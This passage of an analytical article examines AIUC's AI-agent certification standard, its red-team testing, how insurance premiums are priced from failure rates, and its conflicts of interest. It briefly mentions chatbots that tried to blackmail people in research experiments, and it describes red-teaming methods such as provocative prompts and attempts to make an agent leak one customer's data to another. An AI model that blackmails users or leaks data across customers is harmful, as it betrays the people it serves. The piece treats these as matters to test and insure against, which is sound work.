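His duties are less clear. The podcast's host, Raj Krishnamurthy, said that Meyer works with Dattani on certification. Dattani answered most of the questions about insurers, the business model and AIUC's outside advisers, and asked listeners who wanted to become advisers to write to him. He managed outside relationships at METR too. He also said he had spent a decade at McKinsey, helping large companies get comfortable with the risks of cloud computing and other new technology. This account is closer to METR's old biography of him than to McKinsey's.

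The biography printed with his Transformer op-ed is good evidence that he was on METR's board at the time, but it doesn't establish that he still is in late 2026. According to the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy on its website, METR commits to reduce conflicts where possible and to use its assessments of companies to disclose any that remain. The summary contains no specific rule about board members' other jobs.

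### What AIUC-1 requires

*Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that AIUC-1 has 51 requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Reliability includes hallucinations (answers the AI makes up) and failed attempts to use other software. Some requirements are optional. For example, a product that can't generate video doesn't need a test for deepfakes.

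AIUC met more than 500 people at companies that use AI before it published the standard. Kvist said on The Cognitive Revolution that they agreed on most of it, except for harm to society. A company buying a customer-service agent may see little point in checking whether it could help someone launch a cyberattack. AIUC included such risks anyway, because one bad incident could set back the whole industry. Dattani has since said that the standard should also cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as AI becomes able to provide it.

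Other organisations, including NIST, the American standards agency, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publish guidance on AI risk. Dattani told Security & GRC Decoded that these frameworks set out principles and practices but don't specify what evidence would show whether a company has met them. He thinks AIUC-1 does specify that evidence.

Kvist had described the standard more modestly six months earlier, saying that much of it requires disclosure and leaves the buyer to decide what is acceptable, since a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks. The two accounts are compatible because an auditor can establish that an agent has a filter against hallucinations and report how often the filter fails, but the buyer still has to decide whether that is good enough.

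### How an agent gets its certificate

Dattani said that a company often needs six months to get ready. The work varies widely. AIUC's largest customer, which has thousands of employees, spent only a handful of hours on it. Another customer had two or three employees when AIUC started working with it, and AIUC had to help it put the required safeguards in place.

Certification then takes about eight weeks, and AIUC spends the first four testing the agent. Meyer said the team finds out what the agent does and what data it can reach, then writes tests to match. The team takes ideas from real incidents, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and from research, including experiments in which chatbots tried to blackmail people.

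To test for offensive speech, AIUC sends the agent prompts meant to provoke it and grades the answers. It also inspects the code to see which safeguards the developer has installed. The same kind of prompting can show whether an agent will leak data. If one agent serves several companies, the testers try to make it reveal one company's records to another.

Outside auditors spend the last four weeks checking the company's policies and code. The company then gets a report of about a hundred pages to show its customers. The certificate lasts a year. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and adds the results to the report. When Labenz guessed that certification costs between five and six figures, Kvist said that was broadly right.

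Kvist said that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25 percent of the time in the first round of tests, and that fixes often cut the failure rate by 90 percent. These are AIUC's own figures, and a developer can more easily block attacks it has already seen. Labenz raised this problem by citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others in which human testers got past every defence. Kvist replied that testing has no neat stopping point, and that buyers will decide how much assurance they want to pay for.

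Buyers also need to check what the certificate covers. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer chooses which product, tools and data to include. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society. Stan's article describes every requirement as backed by quarterly red teaming, which sounds stricter than Zeltser's account.

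### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers normally wait a few years to see what a new technology costs them. Dattani thinks this won't work for AI, because insurers can learn little about the risk of a coding agent such as Claude Code from losses caused by ChatGPT. Insurers also never hear about many losses. He cited a study by the accounting firm EY in which large companies were losing around a million dollars to AI failures, and said businesses often just write off smaller losses.

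AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. Dattani said that most major insurers had filed for such exclusions.

AIUC's substitute for past claims is test results. It runs thousands of simulated conversations to estimate how often an agent fails, and insurers estimate the cost of each failure from their experience with data leaks and lawsuits. In its simplest form, the calculation for each kind of failure is:

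Expected yearly loss = number of occasions × failure rate × average cost

Take a shop's customer-service agent. All the numbers here are illustrative:

| | Attempts to steal customer data | Conversations about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions per year | 100 | 200,000 |
| Failure rate in tests | 2% | 0.05% |
| Expected failures | 2 | 100 |
| Average cost of a failure | $50,000 | $300 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $30,000 |

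The total is $130,000. An insurer that expects to pay out 65 cents of every premium dollar would charge $200,000. If the agent had failed 20 percent of the data attacks, the premium would be nearly $1.6 million.

Testing measures the failure rate well. If the agent fails 100 of 5,000 simulated attacks, the true rate for those attacks is probably between 1.6 and 2.4 percent. But more simulations can't predict how many people will attack the agent next year. If there are 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the expected loss from stolen data rises to $1 million. Meyer said that AIUC chooses a mix of tests that it thinks represents real use, and that judgment can matter more than the number of tests.

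Rare failures are also hard to detect by testing. An agent that passes 3,000 tests without a mistake could still fail once in every 1,000 conversations, which would be 200 failures over 200,000 conversations.

The average cost is easier to control, because an insurer can agree to pay a fixed sum when the AI misbehaves in a defined way. Dattani suggested this on The Cognitive Revolution, and it is the same idea as the parametric triggers in his 2023 McKinsey article. With a fixed payout, the insurer knows what each failure will cost, but the customer may lose more than the policy pays.

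The estimate can go wrong in three ways after the insurer has sold the policy:

- **New attacks.** Suppose someone discovers a trick that works 60 percent of the time. The same 100 attempts would produce 60 leaks and cost $3 million, or 15 times the premium.
- **Changing models.** Suppose the developer switches to a new model just after a quarterly test, and the failure rate for data attacks rises from 2 to 10 percent. Over three months, the expected loss from those attacks would be $125,000 instead of $25,000. The next test should catch the change, so this problem is easier to contain.
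- **Correlated failures.** Suppose 500 companies buy the same policy. The insurer collects $100 million and expects to pay $65 million. If all 500 agents use the same underlying model, and one flaw in it costs each company $1 million, the insurer owes $500 million.

Red teaming therefore works best for pricing frequent, moderate losses that don't all happen at once. It is still a better basis for a price than no data, and AIUC can replace old test results much faster than an insurer can collect claims. But Dattani's objection to historical data applies to test results too, since they describe only the model AIUC tested and the attacks its testers knew about.

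### Customers, advisers and partners

AIUC arranges cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share large or unusual risks. Dattani described the cover as an errors and omissions policy, which pays when a company's product or service fails a customer. Only companies with AIUC-1 certification can use it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, got a policy in February 2026.

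AIUC revised the standard in July 2026 to deal with coding agents. In August, Lovable, which lets people build software by describing what they want, became the first coding-agent platform to get the certificate. Stan reports that 80 percent of people who build with Lovable are non-technical. Most of them probably can't check the code themselves, so they depend on the platform's safeguards more than a programmer would.

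Stan also writes that customers who use a certified agent are insured and that the certifying body underwrites the risk, but both claims are misleading. Dattani said certified companies can choose whether to buy insurance, and AIUC doesn't pay the claims. He told Labenz that AIUC preferred to work with established insurers rather than build up the money to pay claims itself.

Dattani said that the group that advises AIUC on the standard started with about 50 people and had grown to 250 six months later, by the time of the 2026 podcast. Most are security and risk leaders at large companies. In 2025 they included Anthropic's deputy security chief and people from JPMorgan Chase. The group also has academics from Stanford and MIT, legal scholars, and Dean Ball, who worked on President Trump's AI Action Plan. Members compare experiences in private meetings and review changes to the standard every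 quarter. About a hundred of them worked with AIUC on a paper about how security teams should respond to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities.

In September 2026 Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reported that AIUC had raised $40 million, without specifying whether this included the seed round.

The following month AIUC announced a partnership with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the two organizations offer a joint review that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used report on how a company protects customer data. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

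The partnership gives AIUC-1 some of the outside recognition it lacked. It is also a slightly awkward choice, because Dattani had said only months earlier that AIUC must avoid "another SOC two". He thought auditors had applied that standard inconsistently and let it become hollow.

### One company in several roles

According to Zeltser, Zack Korman argues that having one company write the standard, test the agents, issue the certificates and sell the insurance creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser agrees that this is the most important question about AIUC-1, and he too compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies.

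Krishnamurthy put a similar point to Dattani on the podcast. In cybersecurity, he said, different organisations usually write the standards, advise companies and audit them. Dattani replied that AIUC had done all of these jobs at launch because doing them together showed where the standard was unclear or incomplete. AIUC was now bringing in others, though it would keep doing some of the work itself. By then, the division of labour looked like this:

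| Job | Who does it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC | Outside advisers review each change |
| Preparing the company | AIUC or an outside service provider | Auditors later check the safeguards |
| Testing the agent | AIUC | AIUC plans to admit outside testers |
| Auditing policies and code | Firms such as Schellman | AIUC trains the auditors and checks their work |
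| Issuing the certificate | AIUC | No outside body accredits AIUC |
| Insuring the agent | Insurers at Lloyd's | AIUC supplies the test data |

The outside auditors are an improvement, but the developer chooses its auditor. Zeltser worries that auditors will compete for repeat business by promising quick, easy audits, as some have done with SOC 2. AIUC's checks on their work could prevent this if AIUC is willing to upset a paying customer.

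Technical testing is the most important job that AIUC still does itself. Dattani said it is very hard to tell whether someone else has run thousands of complicated tests properly. That is a good reason to be careful about sharing the work, but outsiders have the same difficulty judging AIUC's tests.

Many of the advisers who review the standard buy AI products, so they have good reason to want it strict. Dattani also expects the advisers to hold AIUC to account. But reviewing a requirement's wording doesn't show whether AIUC graded a particular agent fairly.

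His main answer, which he gave Labenz, is that AIUC would earn less after large losses because it is a managing general agent. In 2026 he described the payment as a fee from insurers for using AIUC's test data, but still argued that AIUC's income would depend on how well it priced the policies. A fixed fee for data would create a much weaker incentive than a share of the profit.

Even a share of the profit might be small compared with certification fees. Suppose AIUC charges a developer $100,000 for a certificate and earns a 15 percent commission on a $200,000 premium. If it loses the whole $30,000 commission after a bad year, it still keeps 77 percent of its income from that customer. If it had refused the certificate, it might have earned nothing. And when a certified company doesn't buy insurance, AIUC has no commission to lose.

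AIUC has more at stake than one year's commission, since losing the Lloyd's insurers would also make its certificate less attractive. The insurers have their own money at risk and can examine the test data before they agree to a policy. But investors who trusted the rating agencies also had their own money at risk, and many of them didn't check.

This discipline also depends on insurers noticing mistakes, which is hard with few claims. If AIUC insured 50 customers and estimated that each had a 2 percent chance of a serious claim in a year, it would expect one claim. If the real chance were 4 percent, AIUC would still have a 40 percent chance of seeing at most one. It could therefore underestimate the risk by half and look accurate for a year or more.

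Dattani's reply shows that AIUC has some incentive to be strict, which the rating agencies largely lacked. It doesn't yet show that this outweighs the incentive to earn certification fees. AIUC could make the case much more convincing by publishing the terms of its commission and comparing the losses it predicted with the claims insurers paid.
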